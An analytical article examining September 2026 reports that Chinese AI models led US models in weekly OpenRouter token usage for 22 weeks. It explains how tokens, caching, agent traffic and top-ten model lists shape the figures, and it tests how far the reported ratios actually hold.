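# The 22-week lead of Chinese over US AI models in weekly usage on OpenRouter

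## What was reported in September 2026

*Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (Cheng Yu, China Daily, 28 September 2026) reported that Chinese large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text and computer code, had led US models in weekly usage for 22 weeks in a row. The figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers one connection to hundreds of these models and publishes rankings of how much text each one handles. From Monday 21 September to Sunday 27 September, Chinese models processed 62.22 trillion tokens and US models 14.2 trillion, a ratio of about 4.4 to 1. Tokens are the units of text, often pieces of words, that models process and their operators bill for. The first of the 22 weeks therefore began on Monday 27 April.

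Three of the five most-used models that week came from Chinese developers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was first for the second week running, with 19.6 trillion tokens. GLM 5.3 Flash, from Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese), was second with 16.3 trillion, and Tencent's Hy4 preview was fourth with 9.64 trillion. Either of the top two processed more tokens than all the US models in the comparison combined. Space Bunny Alpha was third with nearly 14 trillion tokens, which are not counted in either national total because nobody had confirmed who developed it.

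Cheng quoted two Chinese researchers on the causes. Hu Yanping, a professor at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, named a broader choice of models, competitive prices, open release and fast updates. Hu added that companies choosing a model increasingly weigh price against performance, and consider how well it works with tools and business software as well as how intelligent it is. Zhong Xinlong, who directs an AI research office at the China Center for Information Industry Development, put more weight on engineering speed. Zhong said Chinese developers have become faster at taking a model from testing to release, moving users to it and making it available on many platforms at once. Both accounts are plausible, but Cheng published no data that would distinguish between the causes.

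### The terms behind the figures

OpenRouter has a chat page, but its main product is access to language models through an API, the interface through which a program sends text to a model and gets an answer. A single request, or call, may be a one-line question of a few tokens or a large body of code running to hundreds of thousands, so a weekly token total can't be converted into a number of people or questions. Chinese reports use a word for weekly usage that means "call volume", and some English versions keep that phrase, but the figures are in tokens, not calls.

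An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task with tools. For example, it might request code from the model, run the tests, send back any error messages and repeat until the tests pass. One instruction from a person can therefore lead to many requests. Zhong told China Daily that agents that write code, search databases and call outside tools can use far more tokens than an ordinary chatbot conversation.

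An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, anyone can download. Any company with suitable hardware can then run the model and sell access to it. Tencent released Hy4 preview as an open-weight model on 28 August. In these reports, a Chinese model is one whose developer is based in China, but it may run on computers in the United States and be used by a programmer in Brazil. The totals of 62.22 trillion and 14.2 trillion tokens are therefore not estimates of how much AI people in China and the United States use.

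### OpenRouter

The research firm Contrary Research reports that Alex Atallah, the chief executive, and Louis Vichy, the chief technology officer, founded OpenRouter in 2023. Atallah had earlier co-founded OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, according to Real Python's reference entry *OpenRouter*.

OpenRouter is a middleman between developers and providers, the companies that run the models. As its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, a developer opens an account, buys credits and sends requests to OpenRouter in a single standard format, whichever model they are for. OpenRouter forwards each request to a provider of that model and tries the next one if the first returns an error. The provider reports how many tokens it processed, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from the developer's credits. OpenRouter logs the time, model and token counts for each request, which is all the data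 needed to rank models by tokens. By default, it does not keep the text itself.

OpenRouter adds no markup to providers' prices. It earns its money mainly from a fee on credit purchases, which it put at 5.5 percent in late 2025, with a minimum of 80 cents. Customers can also use their own provider accounts, and above a monthly allowance they pay OpenRouter 5 percent of its normal price for the same work. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund estimated the company's revenue in July 2026 at an annual rate of $140 million. Because the fee is a share of spending, OpenRouter earns less per token when customers use cheaper models. Asplund estimates that its revenue per token has fallen by about 60 percent since March, as cheaper Chinese models took over more of the traffic.

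In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter. OpenRouter's announcement of the sale (2026) said it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day, offered over 400 models, had over 10 million developers and companies in its community, and employed 90 people. It did not say how many of the 10 million send a request in a given week. Stripe said more than 80 providers served the models. Neither company disclosed the price. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) noted that the New York Times reported $7.5 billion and Axios more than $8 billion, and that investors had valued OpenRouter at about $1.3 billion earlier in the year. Stripe announced on 10 November that it had completed the purchase (FinWave Japan, *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了*, 2026).

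OpenRouter's ownership has some bearing on how far to trust its rankings. Stripe sells payment services, not language models. The earlier investors included Nvidia and CapitalG, a venture arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, so if anything they had ties to the American side of the comparison. It is hard to see which of these companies would gain from flattering DeepSeek. OpenRouter does gain from attention to its public rankings. *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026), published by its law firm Orrick, calls them a key source of industry data. A law firm can be expected to praise its client, but the Chinese financial press also treats the rankings as a key source every Monday.

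### From the ranking to the headline

OpenRouter's weekly ranking lists individual models. Journalists calculate the totals for China and the United States by grouping the most-used models by the developer's home country and adding up each group's usage. National Business Daily, a financial newspaper in Chengdu, does this most regularly. Its report on the 22nd week, Song Xinyue's (2026) *中国AI大模型调用量连续二十二周领跑* ("Chinese AI models lead in usage for the 22nd week running"), appeared at 10:25 a.m. on 28 September, almost thirteen hours before the time stamp on the China Daily article. Song presented the figures as the newspaper's own calculation from OpenRouter's latest data. The report gave a total of 146 trillion tokens for all models and, "among the listed models", 62.22 trillion for China and 14.2 trillion for the United States. The listed models are the nine or ten at the top of the ranking,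 so the two national totals leave out nearly half of the week's tokens.

Two earlier reports used the same sentences in the same order. Song's *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑* (2026), published on 29 June, covered the ninth week and gave 20.39 trillion tokens for China and 4.25 trillion for the United States. *中国AI大模型调用量连续二十周领跑* (2026), published on 14 September, covered the 20th week.

At 10:49 on 28 September, 24 minutes after the original story, the portal Sina carried a version from another outlet, 新浪网's *中国AI大模型调用量连续二十二周领跑* (2026), with the same numbers and the first part of the same headline. It still opened with "calculated from OpenRouter's latest data", but it omitted the name of the newspaper that had done the calculation. By that night Cheng, in China Daily, attributed the 22-week lead to "the latest data" from OpenRouter, and a reader would naturally suppose that the platform itself had compared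 the two countries.

Cheng also left out the word "listed" and the total of 146 trillion, so readers can't tell that the two countries' figures cover only part of the traffic. The percentages Cheng chose also favored the story. Cheng gave the weekly growth of DeepSeek's model (24 percent) and Z.ai's (16 percent). Song had reported both, but also that Tencent's model fell 23 percent and the Chinese total fell 7.77 percent, while the US total hardly changed.

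Yicai, a business news group in Shanghai, also publishes the comparison. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), dated 17 September, put the totals for the 20th week at nearly 61.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 21.8 trillion for US models. Three days earlier, Song had arrived at 61.17 and 21.76 trillion. Yicai credited "the latest data released by the platform", and its reporter may have added up the same short list independently. Even so, the agreement between the two outlets confirms only the arithmetic, because both depend on the same OpenRouter ranking.

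The original newspaper article, not later coverage, first presented OpenRouter's figures as global. Song called the 146 trillion tokens the total usage of AI models worldwide and placed China "firmly first globally". The number is OpenRouter's own traffic, as a comparison from August shows. For the week of 3 to 9 August, *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026), an article on 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, gave a "global" total of 69 trillion tokens. Ten days later, OpenRouter put its own traffic at a little over 10 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 70 trillion a week.

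Later outlets made it harder to notice that the figures covered only OpenRouter. The China Daily headline uses the phrase "global AI usage" and omits OpenRouter, though the first sentence of the article names the platform. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), published in the Global Times on 12 October, states that "AI models worldwide processed 172 trillion tokens" in the 24th week. The article names OpenRouter one paragraph earlier and credits National Business Daily, but the sentence is false by itself, and people tend to quote such sentences without the surrounding text.

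A week later, two Chinese sites reported the 25th week within minutes of each other. 东方财富网's *中国大模型周调用量连续二十五周超过美国* (2026), on a financial portal, kept the comparison with the United States in its headline and credited only OpenRouter's data. 钛媒体's *中国大模型周调用量连续二十五周居全球首位*, on the technology site TMTPost, was more careful about credit and named National Business Daily at the end. But its headline made the broader claim that Chinese models had ranked first in the world for 25 consecutive weeks, and mentioned neither OpenRouter nor the United States.

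Such headlines invite the conclusion that Chinese AI has overtaken American AI. The August article on 华侨网 mentioned people who had drawn this conclusion from the ranking, and called it a little hasty. Yicai was consistently more careful, and kept "on OpenRouter" in its headlines. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), which reported on the 30th week, warned that the figures cannot be equated with world market shares because they cover only traffic on the platform.

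Zhong, who had just praised the Chinese developers' engineering, warned in the last paragraph of Cheng's article that heavy usage does not necessarily mean technological leadership or commercial success. This would be true even if OpenRouter's data covered every token in the world, since a model can attract heavy use by being cheap and good enough. According to Zhong, the next challenge for the Chinese companies is to turn their cost advantage into reliable services, stronger developer ecosystems and higher-value business applications.

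## How OpenRouter counts tokens and requests

OpenRouter collects counts for each request, and the weekly totals for China and the United States are sums of those counts. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter. The agent's first request contains the model's name, the programmer's instruction, the relevant code and a list of tools that the model can call through the agent, such as a program that runs the tests.

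OpenRouter then chooses among the providers that run this model. It mostly chose the cheapest until November 2026, when it introduced a routing engine that also weighs speed and reliability. Developers can override the choice. For example, they can add "floor" to a model's name to sort the providers by price, according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*. OpenRouter credits the tokens to the model, whichever provider runs it.

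The provider uses the model's tokenizer to split the text into tokens, the pieces of text the model can read. The model then generates its answer, in this case probably an instruction to run the test. OpenRouter passes the answer to the agent and logs the provider's counts of input, output, reasoning and cached tokens.

Finally, OpenRouter adds the tokens to the model's total for the day. Its days run from midnight to midnight in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so a week that ends on Sunday night UTC ends at 8 a.m. on Monday in Beijing. National Business Daily published its report on the 22nd week at 10:25 a.m. Beijing time, 2 hours and 25 minutes after that week ended.

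The "This Week" tab on OpenRouter's page covers the latest seven complete days rather than Monday to Sunday, so its totals can differ widely from those in news reports. Yicai Global reported that Tencent's Hy4 preview processed 16.8 trillion tokens from 7 to 13 September, but the total for the seven days to 15 September was 13.6 trillion.

### What the ranking includes

In *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, OpenRouter defines a model's total as its prompt (input) tokens plus its completion (output) tokens. It says these totals match the public chart.

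The ranking almost certainly counts both reasoning tokens, which a model generates while it works through a problem before giving its final answer, and cache reads, the input that a provider has already processed and reuses, although its rules mention neither. A sample record in OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting* has 194 input tokens, 2 output tokens and a total of 196. It lists cache reads under input and reasoning tokens under output. Both are zero in the sample, but 100 tokens written to the cache are also listed under input, and they do not raise the total to 296. The input and output counts therefore already include the items listed under them.

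The ranking may leave out cached input for models from Anthropic, the US developer of Claude. In Anthropic's request format, "input tokens" means only the input that did not come from the cache. OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting* keeps this convention for developers who use that format. If the ranking did the same, it would omit most of the text that agents using Claude send repeatedly, and the US total would be too low. The ranking probably does count cache reads, because its formula uses the field names of another format, in which they are part of the input, but the rules for the ranking don't confirm this.

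OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) counts free as well as paid traffic, and lists the free and paid versions of a model separately. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was ninth in the seven days to 15 September with 3.41 trillion tokens, all from its free version. OpenRouter also lists dated releases of a model separately. DeepSeek V4 Flash appeared twice in that ranking, with 11.5 trillion tokens for the July release and 4.32 trillion for the April one. A model whose traffic is split between versions can therefore miss the top ten even if its combined total would have put it there.

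OpenRouter removes requests that a user or app keeps private before it adds up the tokens for its ranking. According to OpenRouter's *Data API*, the public figures also leave out private models, private endpoints (connections to a model that are not open to everyone) and "zero-data-retention" traffic, which comes from customers who require that nobody keep a copy of their text. OpenRouter does not publish how much traffic it excludes. Companies with strict privacy rules probably account for much of it, and if they favor US models, the ranking understates US usage.

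OpenRouter's published rules also don't specify whether the ranking includes traffic that customers pay for through their own provider accounts. Nor does OpenRouter explain how it treats an attempt that fails after the provider has processed some tokens, or whether it later corrects the totals of past days. Nothing suggests that any of these gaps would favor one country, but nobody outside the company can check.

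#### Different tokenizers

OpenRouter uses the token counts that each provider reports from its own tokenizer. It warns that tokens from different providers are therefore "not directly comparable." If one tokenizer splits a page of code into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,200, the second model's count is 20 percent higher for the same page. The Chinese and US totals each combine tokens from several developers, so both have this problem.

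Differences between tokenizers are unlikely to explain the lead. Two modern tokenizers usually produce counts that differ by much less than a factor of two for ordinary text and code, and the Chinese total in the 22nd week was 4.4 times the US total. Differences in how much models write may matter more, since a model that reasons at length before each answer generates more tokens for the same task.

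### Why agents use so many tokens

A model keeps no memory between API requests. If the repaired code fails the test again, the agent has to resend the original instruction, the code and the model's first answer, and add the new error message. The conversation grows with every step, and the agent resends nearly all of it each time.

An agent might make 20 calls to a model, starting with 10,000 tokens of context (the instructions, code and other text the model needs for the task). Each later call adds 2,000 tokens for the model's previous answer and the result of the tool it used.

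| Call | Input tokens | New | Repeated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 28,000 | 2,000 | 26,000 |
| 20 | 48,000 | 2,000 | 46,000 |
| All 20 calls | 580,000 | 48,000 | 532,000 |

Of the 580,000 input tokens the agent sends, 48,000 are new and 532,000, or 92 percent, are repeats. In general, an agent that makes *n* calls, starts with *c* tokens and adds *a* tokens per call sends *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of input. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so long tasks have a large effect on the ranking. With 40 calls instead of 20, the same agent would send 1.96 million tokens, more than three times as many, and only 88,000 of them would be new.

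Repeated text takes the provider much less work to process than new text. If a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the results of its earlier processing. This is called a cache read, and providers usually charge a small fraction of the normal input price for it. OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* explains that each provider has its own cache, so OpenRouter normally sends follow-up requests to the provider that handled the earlier one. Not every repeat becomes a cache read. If an agent changes a line near the beginning of its instructions, the provider has to process everything after that line again. The ranking counts a repeated token as one token whether or not it was read from the cache.

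Actual usage looks much like the example. Yicai Global reported on 17 September, citing OpenRouter, that about 90 percent of the volume of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came from cache reads. For comparison, the example's total must also include the model's answers. If each of the 20 answers is 500 tokens long, they add 10,000 tokens of output, and repeats make up 90 percent of the new total of 590,000. Other assumptions would give other shares, so the exact match is partly luck. If the agent stopped after five calls, repeats would make up only 74 percent of its input. The high share of cache reads suggests that much of the model's traffic comes from long agent sessions, or from other programs that repeatedly send the same long text.

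If the 90 percent still applied in the 22nd week, about 17.6 trillion of the model's 19.6 trillion tokens were cache reads, and about 2 trillion were not. The cache reads were real usage, since developers sent and paid for those tokens, and they were necessary for the model to continue its work. But the 19.6 trillion total is a poor measure of how much new text the model read and wrote.

Cache reads also inflate the US total, and nobody has published what share of each country's tokens they make up. The comparison could be quite sensitive to these shares. If cache reads made up 90 percent of the tokens in both national totals for the 22nd week, removing them would leave the ratio at 4.4 to 1. If they made up 90 percent of the Chinese total but 70 percent of the US total, removing them would leave 6.2 trillion Chinese tokens and 4.3 trillion US tokens, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. These percentages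 are illustrative, because the figure for V4.1 Flash may not hold for other Chinese models.

#### How much of the traffic comes from agents

In August, Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of data, published an estimate of how many tokens agents and people use. According to *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), a commentary on Walker's figures, people last used more tokens than agents on 6 February 2026. By 10 August, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion, so agents used about five times as many. In six months, agents' usage had grown 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold.

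The commentary gives 7.3 trillion and 1.4 trillion as weekly amounts, but they must be daily averages. They add up to 8.7 trillion, while OpenRouter's total for the week of 3 to 9 August was 69 trillion. As daily averages, they come to about 61 trillion a week, which is at least close to that total.

OpenRouter's division between agents and people is an estimate based on seven signals of account behavior, and the company has not published their weights. Estimates of the cached share also vary. Walker put cache reads at about 70 percent of agents' total usage. The venture capital firm a16z put them at over 85 percent of "token burn", which may not be the same quantity. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026), a summary of a16z's newsletter, attributes the high share to the pattern in the example above, in which an agent begins with a long prompt,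 perhaps containing company policies or coding guidelines, and adds to it step by step.

More tokens do not always mean more work. The commentary on Walker's figures describes agents that download irrelevant files or keep repeating a failed step. Both raise a model's position in the ranking, while careful engineering lowers it. The same commentary describes a prototype from GitHub, the code-hosting company, that shortens documents agents read repeatedly. In GitHub's example, it cut a text from 996 tokens to 480. An agent using the short version would do the same job but add about half as many tokens to the ranking each time it read the document.

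### The ranking by requests

OpenRouter also publishes each developer's share of text requests, which counts every call equally, however long it is. The agent in the example makes 20 requests and uses 590,000 tokens. A program that sorts 20 short customer messages, at 500 tokens each, also makes 20 requests but uses only 10,000 tokens.

The two countries are close in requests. According to *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*, a Yicai report that the Securities Times republished on 7 December 2026, four Chinese developers received 43.9 percent of text requests in the week from 30 November to 6 December, and four US developers received 46.9 percent. But the Chinese models in the top ten processed 6.4 times as many tokens that week as the US models in the top ten. DeepSeek led the developers' ranking with 30.6 percent of requests, followed by OpenAI with 21.4 percent and Google with 17.6 percent.

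The US lead in requests was new, or at least not constant. A mid-November version of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* gives the shares of requests for the week that began on 2 November. Four Chinese developers had a total of 47.2 percent: DeepSeek had 31.8 percent, Z.ai 7.4 percent, Alibaba's Qwen 5.7 percent and Tencent 2.3 percent. OpenAI had 19.3 percent, Google 13.6 percent and Anthropic 5.8 percent, a total of 38.7 percent. A fourth US developer could have added at most 2.3 percentage points, since the rankings would have listed it separately if its share had been larger. The top four Chinese developers were therefore at least six points ahead of the top four US developers.

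The page also lists the change in each developer's requests since the previous week, which allows a rough calculation for the week of 26 October. The same four Chinese developers received about a quarter more requests than the three US ones that week. Z.ai's requests fell 38 percent the following week. By early December, OpenAI and Google had together gained about six percentage points, and the US developers were ahead. Swings this large within six weeks make it unwise to conclude from the December figures that US models generally lead in requests.

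#### Tokens per request

Yicai put the platform's total for the week to 6 December at 235 trillion tokens and 8.16 billion text requests. That is about 29,000 tokens per request, which happens to match the average call in the agent example (580,000 tokens over 20 calls). A mixture of very short requests and a few enormous ones could produce the same average, but 29,000 tokens is far more than people normally type into a chat window.

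A year earlier OpenRouter handled about 1.1 billion text requests a week, and the number has since risen more than sevenfold. Yicai gave no token total for that week, but Walker's figures allow an estimate. Dividing the August averages by their growth over six months gives about 0.5 trillion tokens a day each for agents and people in early February, or about 7 trillion a week together. The two figures are nearly equal, as expected around the date when agents overtook people. If traffic was no higher in December 2025 than in February 2026, the average request a year ago had at most about 6,500 tokens and has since grown at least fourfold. OpenRouter's token totals have therefore grown through both more requests and much longer ones.

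Longer requests also help explain why DeepSeek's lead is so much larger in tokens than in requests. In the week to 6 December, its two most-used models processed about 42.2 percent of all tokens, while all its models together received 30.6 percent of requests, so requests to DeepSeek averaged at least 39,700 tokens. Requests to the four US developers averaged at most about 26,000 tokens. Their actual average was certainly lower, because this limit assumes that they processed every token that did not go to the listed Chinese models. Requests to DeepSeek were therefore on average at least one and a half times as long as those to the leading US developers.

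Part of the contrast between the two rankings comes from which models they cover, rather than from length. A developer's share of requests includes all its models, but the national token totals include only the models at the top of the list. Google received 13.6 percent of requests in the week of 2 November, yet none of its models was among the ten most used by tokens in mid-November. A national total made from those ten models would therefore include none of Google's traffic.

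An agent makes many requests for one instruction, so the number of requests is not a count of people either. OpenRouter can also call a model several times while handling a single request that involves tools, and it logs each call as a separate row. It doesn't specify in its rules whether the request ranking counts such a request once or counts every row. OpenRouter cautions that neither the token ranking nor the request ranking measures users or spending.

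## How the totals for China and the United States are added up

Like National Business Daily, Yicai adds up only the top models in OpenRouter's weekly ranking. The Yicai article *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) states that the comparison covers the ten most-used models. The hundreds of other models on the platform count toward neither country's total, although OpenRouter's weekly total includes them.

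OpenRouter's website encourages reporters to count only the leading models. Its chart of weekly usage names those models and combines the rest as "Others", which a reporter can't assign to any country. Reporters could count more models, because OpenRouter offers daily figures for the top 50 to anyone with an API key. Other analysts also count only the named models. For example, the venture capitalist Tunguz calculated that open-weight models had 69.1 percent of the named models' tokens, not of all OpenRouter traffic.

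The top-ten list makes the Chinese share look larger than it is. *AI调用量连续20周超美国，中国大模型靠什么抢市场？* (Liu, September 2026) reported that Chinese models had more than 70 percent of the usage in the top ten. In the week of 7 to 13 September, they processed 61.2 trillion of the platform's 127 trillion tokens (48 percent). The same article cites an OpenRouter chart of all developers, in which Chinese companies had more than 45 percent and US companies about 43 percent. That chart almost certainly counts requests, so it can't replace the token totals, but it suggests a much smaller gap than the top ten does.

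### The lead of 14.1 to 1

The list's effect on the totals shows most clearly in the week of 20 to 26 July. Song (2026), in *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* ("A 14.1-fold lead!"), reported 33 trillion tokens for China and 2.34 trillion for the United States. The platform's total was 58 trillion. The entire US figure came from one model, the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

A week earlier the list had also included two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 in eighth place and Claude Opus 4.8 in ninth. Both then dropped out, leaving the list without an Anthropic model for the first time in almost a year. Song reported that US usage fell by 67.86 percent, which means the US total fell by about 4.9 trillion tokens from about 7.3 trillion.

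Much of that loss was probably usage that moved from the US total to the unlisted remainder, which is the platform's total minus the tokens assigned to China or the United States. Song's figures and growth rates imply that the remainder rose by 3.9 trillion tokens in the same week, from about 18.8 trillion to 22.7 trillion. Some of the increase may have come from other models, but the two Claude models surely did not lose all their users in seven days.

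The ninth and last model on the July list was the free version of Tencent's Hy3, with 1.76 trillion tokens. Either Claude model could therefore have processed almost that much and still counted as zero in the US total. If both had just missed the list, adding them would have raised the US total to about 5.9 trillion and reduced the lead to 5.6 to 1. The other unlisted models would have processed about 19 trillion tokens, more than three times that US total.

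The 14.1 to 1 ratio is correct for eight Chinese models against one US model, but it is a poor measure of the Chinese lead on OpenRouter as a whole.

### How much US usage the list missed in June

For 22 to 28 June, Song gave totals of 20.39 trillion tokens for China and 4.25 trillion for the United States, out of 46.7 trillion on the whole platform. The US models on the list therefore had 9 percent of the platform's tokens. But according to the same article's headline, the US share had fallen to 33 percent.

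The 33 percent comes from the research firm Exponential View, which used OpenRouter data for a report on the AI economy. It found that the combined share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72 percent in June 2025 to 33 percent in June 2026. Thirty-three percent of the week's 46.7 trillion tokens is about 15.4 trillion, more than three and a half times the US total from the list.

Exponential View's share is for June, while Song's total is for one week of that month. Exponential View also counted only three companies, leaving out Nvidia, xAI and all other US developers, so the full US share would be higher than 33 percent. But Song describes the 33 percent as a share of "token requests", which could mean either tokens or requests. If it means requests, and US models received shorter ones, their share of tokens would be lower. Even if their requests were only half as long as the platform's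 average, the three companies would have processed about 7.7 trillion tokens, still well above 4.25 trillion.

The list also leaves out some Chinese usage. A week earlier, DeepSeek's models together processed 8.65 trillion tokens, or 18.5 percent of the platform's total (Song, 2026, *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑*). Two of them, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, accounted for 7.47 trillion. The published Chinese total of 18.81 trillion is exactly the sum of the five leading Chinese models, so it excludes DeepSeek's other 1.18 trillion tokens.

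The list thus included 86 percent of DeepSeek's usage that week. The US models on it had 5.76 trillion tokens, only about 37 percent of what Exponential View's June share would imply for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is probably because DeepSeek's customers concentrated on two models, while the US companies' customers used many. A top-ten list favors a developer with one very popular model over a developer with fifteen moderately popular ones, even if their total usage is the same.

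The totals omit developers from both countries. Alibaba's Qwen models received 4.7 percent of requests in the week beginning 19 October, according to OpenRouter, but none was in the top ten by tokens late that month. The omission of Google was larger, since it was almost certainly the second-place developer, with 20.1 percent of requests.

The full shares still show a large shift toward Chinese models over the year. Liu reported that in the week of 22 September 2025, US developers had about 80 percent of OpenRouter's usage, including about 39 percent for Google, and Chinese developers had less than 20 percent. A year later, the same kind of chart showed the two countries nearly level. Like Exponential View's series, these shares are good evidence of the shift, but not evidence that Chinese models were 4 or 14 times as popular as US models.

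### When the list is enough to prove a lead

The published numbers can be enough to show that Chinese models led in a given week, even without a breakdown of the tokens processed by unlisted models. If the listed Chinese models processed more than half of the platform's tokens, US models must have processed less than half, even if they processed all the rest.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for the size of the lead. If all the remaining tokens on the platform went to US models, the ratio of Chinese to US usage would be *C*/(*T* − *C*). Any unlisted Chinese usage would raise this ratio, since it would add to the Chinese total and leave fewer tokens for US models.

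The table shows the results of this test for eight weeks. *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑* (Song, 2026) gives the figures for 14 to 20 September. The figures for 5 to 11 October come from Chu, and those for 12 to 18 October come from TMTPost. The rest come from Song's and Liu's reports.

| Week in 2026 | Platform total (trillion tokens) | Listed Chinese | Listed US | Ratio of listed totals | Chinese share of platform | Minimum ratio, if the list proves a lead |
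|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 22–28 June | 46.7 | 20.39 | 4.25 | 4.8 | 43.7% | Not proved |
| 20–26 July | 58 | 33 | 2.34 | 14.1 | 56.9% | 1.3 |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 | 48.2% | Not proved |
| 14–20 September | 129 | 67.46 | 14.21 | 4.7 | 52.3% | 1.1 |
| 21–27 September | 146 | 62.22 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 42.6% | Not proved |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 4.6 | 50.4% | 1.02 |
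| 12–18 October | 164 | 79.18 | 17.36 | 4.6 | 48.3% | Not proved |
| 23–29 November | 252 | 165.94 | 18.27 | 9.1 | 65.8% | 1.9 |

China did lead in July, although the reported ratio was misleading. Even if all the unlisted usage had gone to US models, China would have led by 1.3 to 1. The November lead was the most secure of the eight. One DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion tokens that week, and the listed Chinese models together had almost two thirds of the platform's usage. But on the same assumption, China's lead would have been 1.9 to 1, far below the reported 9.1 to 1, because 67.8 trillion tokens were counted in neither country's total.

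The week of 5 to 11 October only just passes. The listed Chinese models had 86.74 trillion tokens, and half of the 172 trillion total is 86 trillion. Rounding doesn't change the result, since even a total of 172.5 trillion would put the threshold at 86.25 trillion. The five leading Chinese models had about 81.8 trillion tokens, so the week passes only because the list also includes lower-ranked Chinese models, which had the other 4.9 trillion.

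China may still have led in a week that fails the test. For 7 to 13 September, the listed Chinese models were about 2.3 trillion tokens short of half the total. Unlisted Chinese models very probably processed more than that, which would give China an outright majority. None of Alibaba's Qwen models was in the top ten in the seven days to 9 September or to 15 September. If Qwen received the same share of requests as in late October, and its requests were of average length, it alone processed about 6 trillion tokens. Its requests could have been less than half the average length and still have closed the gap.

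### The 22nd week

The listed Chinese models accounted for 62.22 trillion of the platform's 146 trillion tokens, which is less than half. The list alone therefore doesn't prove that Chinese models led US models in the week that made the headlines.

The listed Chinese models were 10.8 trillion tokens short of half the total, and the anonymous Space Bunny Alpha processed 13.9 trillion. The published figures therefore establish a Chinese lead only if that model came from a Chinese developer. In that case, China had 76.1 trillion tokens and led the United States by at least 1.09 to 1.

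The evidence suggests that the Shanghai company MiniMax developed Space Bunny Alpha. Song described an outside test in which Space Bunny Alpha and MiniMax's models split each of 50 test strings into the same number of tokens. This is strong evidence, though another developer could have reused MiniMax's tokenizer or built on one of its open-weight models. In late October OpenRouter still listed the model's author as "stealth". By then the model had processed 46.9 trillion tokens in thirty days, more than any US model.

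The newspapers reasonably left an unconfirmed model out of both totals, but it still took third place on a short list and so displaced another model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and Tencent's Hy3, sixth and seventh the week before, both dropped off the list in the 22nd week. This helps explain why the published Chinese total fell by almost 8 percent while the platform's total rose by 13 percent, and it means that actual Chinese usage may not have fallen.

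If Space Bunny Alpha came from a country other than China or the United States, unlisted Chinese models would have needed only about 3.8 trillion tokens to secure China's lead. MiMo-V2.5, Hy3 and Qwen together almost certainly had that many. The lead is in real doubt only if Space Bunny Alpha was American, because unlisted Chinese models would then have needed up to 10.8 trillion tokens. It is plausible but not certain that they had that many.

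OpenRouter's shares by developer cover nearly all of the traffic, but they aren't quite enough to show which country led, because they count requests and the two countries were close on that measure. In the week of 19 October, the five Chinese developers named in the chart had 45.7 percent and the three US ones 44.1 percent. Another 8.3 percent went to a group of smaller developers that includes companies from both countries, among them Nvidia and Xiaomi. If Chinese models received longer requests, as DeepSeek's did in early December, near equality in requests would mean a clear Chinese lead in tokens.

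Two other analysts found Chinese models ahead. Asplund put Chinese open-source models at more than 50 percent of OpenRouter's usage by July. Peter Berezin, chief economist at the investment research firm BCA, said on 26 August that Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter had passed that of US models, according to *中国AI模型token使用量反超美国同行* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Both findings depend on OpenRouter's data, and neither covers the 22nd week. Still, they make a US lead in late September unlikely, especially since the list proves that Chinese models led the week before.

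The size of the lead is much less certain. The reported ratio of 4.4 to 1 would be right for the whole platform only if the unlisted remainder were divided the same way. This seems unlikely, since the remainder contains most of the US companies' models. If Space Bunny Alpha was Chinese and the other 55.7 trillion unlisted tokens were divided equally between the two countries, the ratio would be about 2.5 to 1. If the United States instead had two thirds of those tokens, it would be about 1.8 to 1. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how much the ratio depends on usage that nobody has assigned to a country.

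### Nine models or ten, and versions of the same model

In mid-September OpenRouter described its chart as showing the top ten models, but by late October it had changed the description to nine. The table below the chart lists ten. Reporters can therefore publish different totals for the same week without making a mistake.

Yicai published two Chinese totals for the week of 16 to 22 November. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (Liu, 2026) counted nine models and gave a total of 111.16 trillion tokens. A week later, another article by Liu counted the top ten and gave 114.86 trillion. The extra 3.7 trillion almost certainly came from a Chinese model in tenth place. Both articles gave a US total of 19.21 trillion, and *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (Chen, 2026) named the models included in it, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

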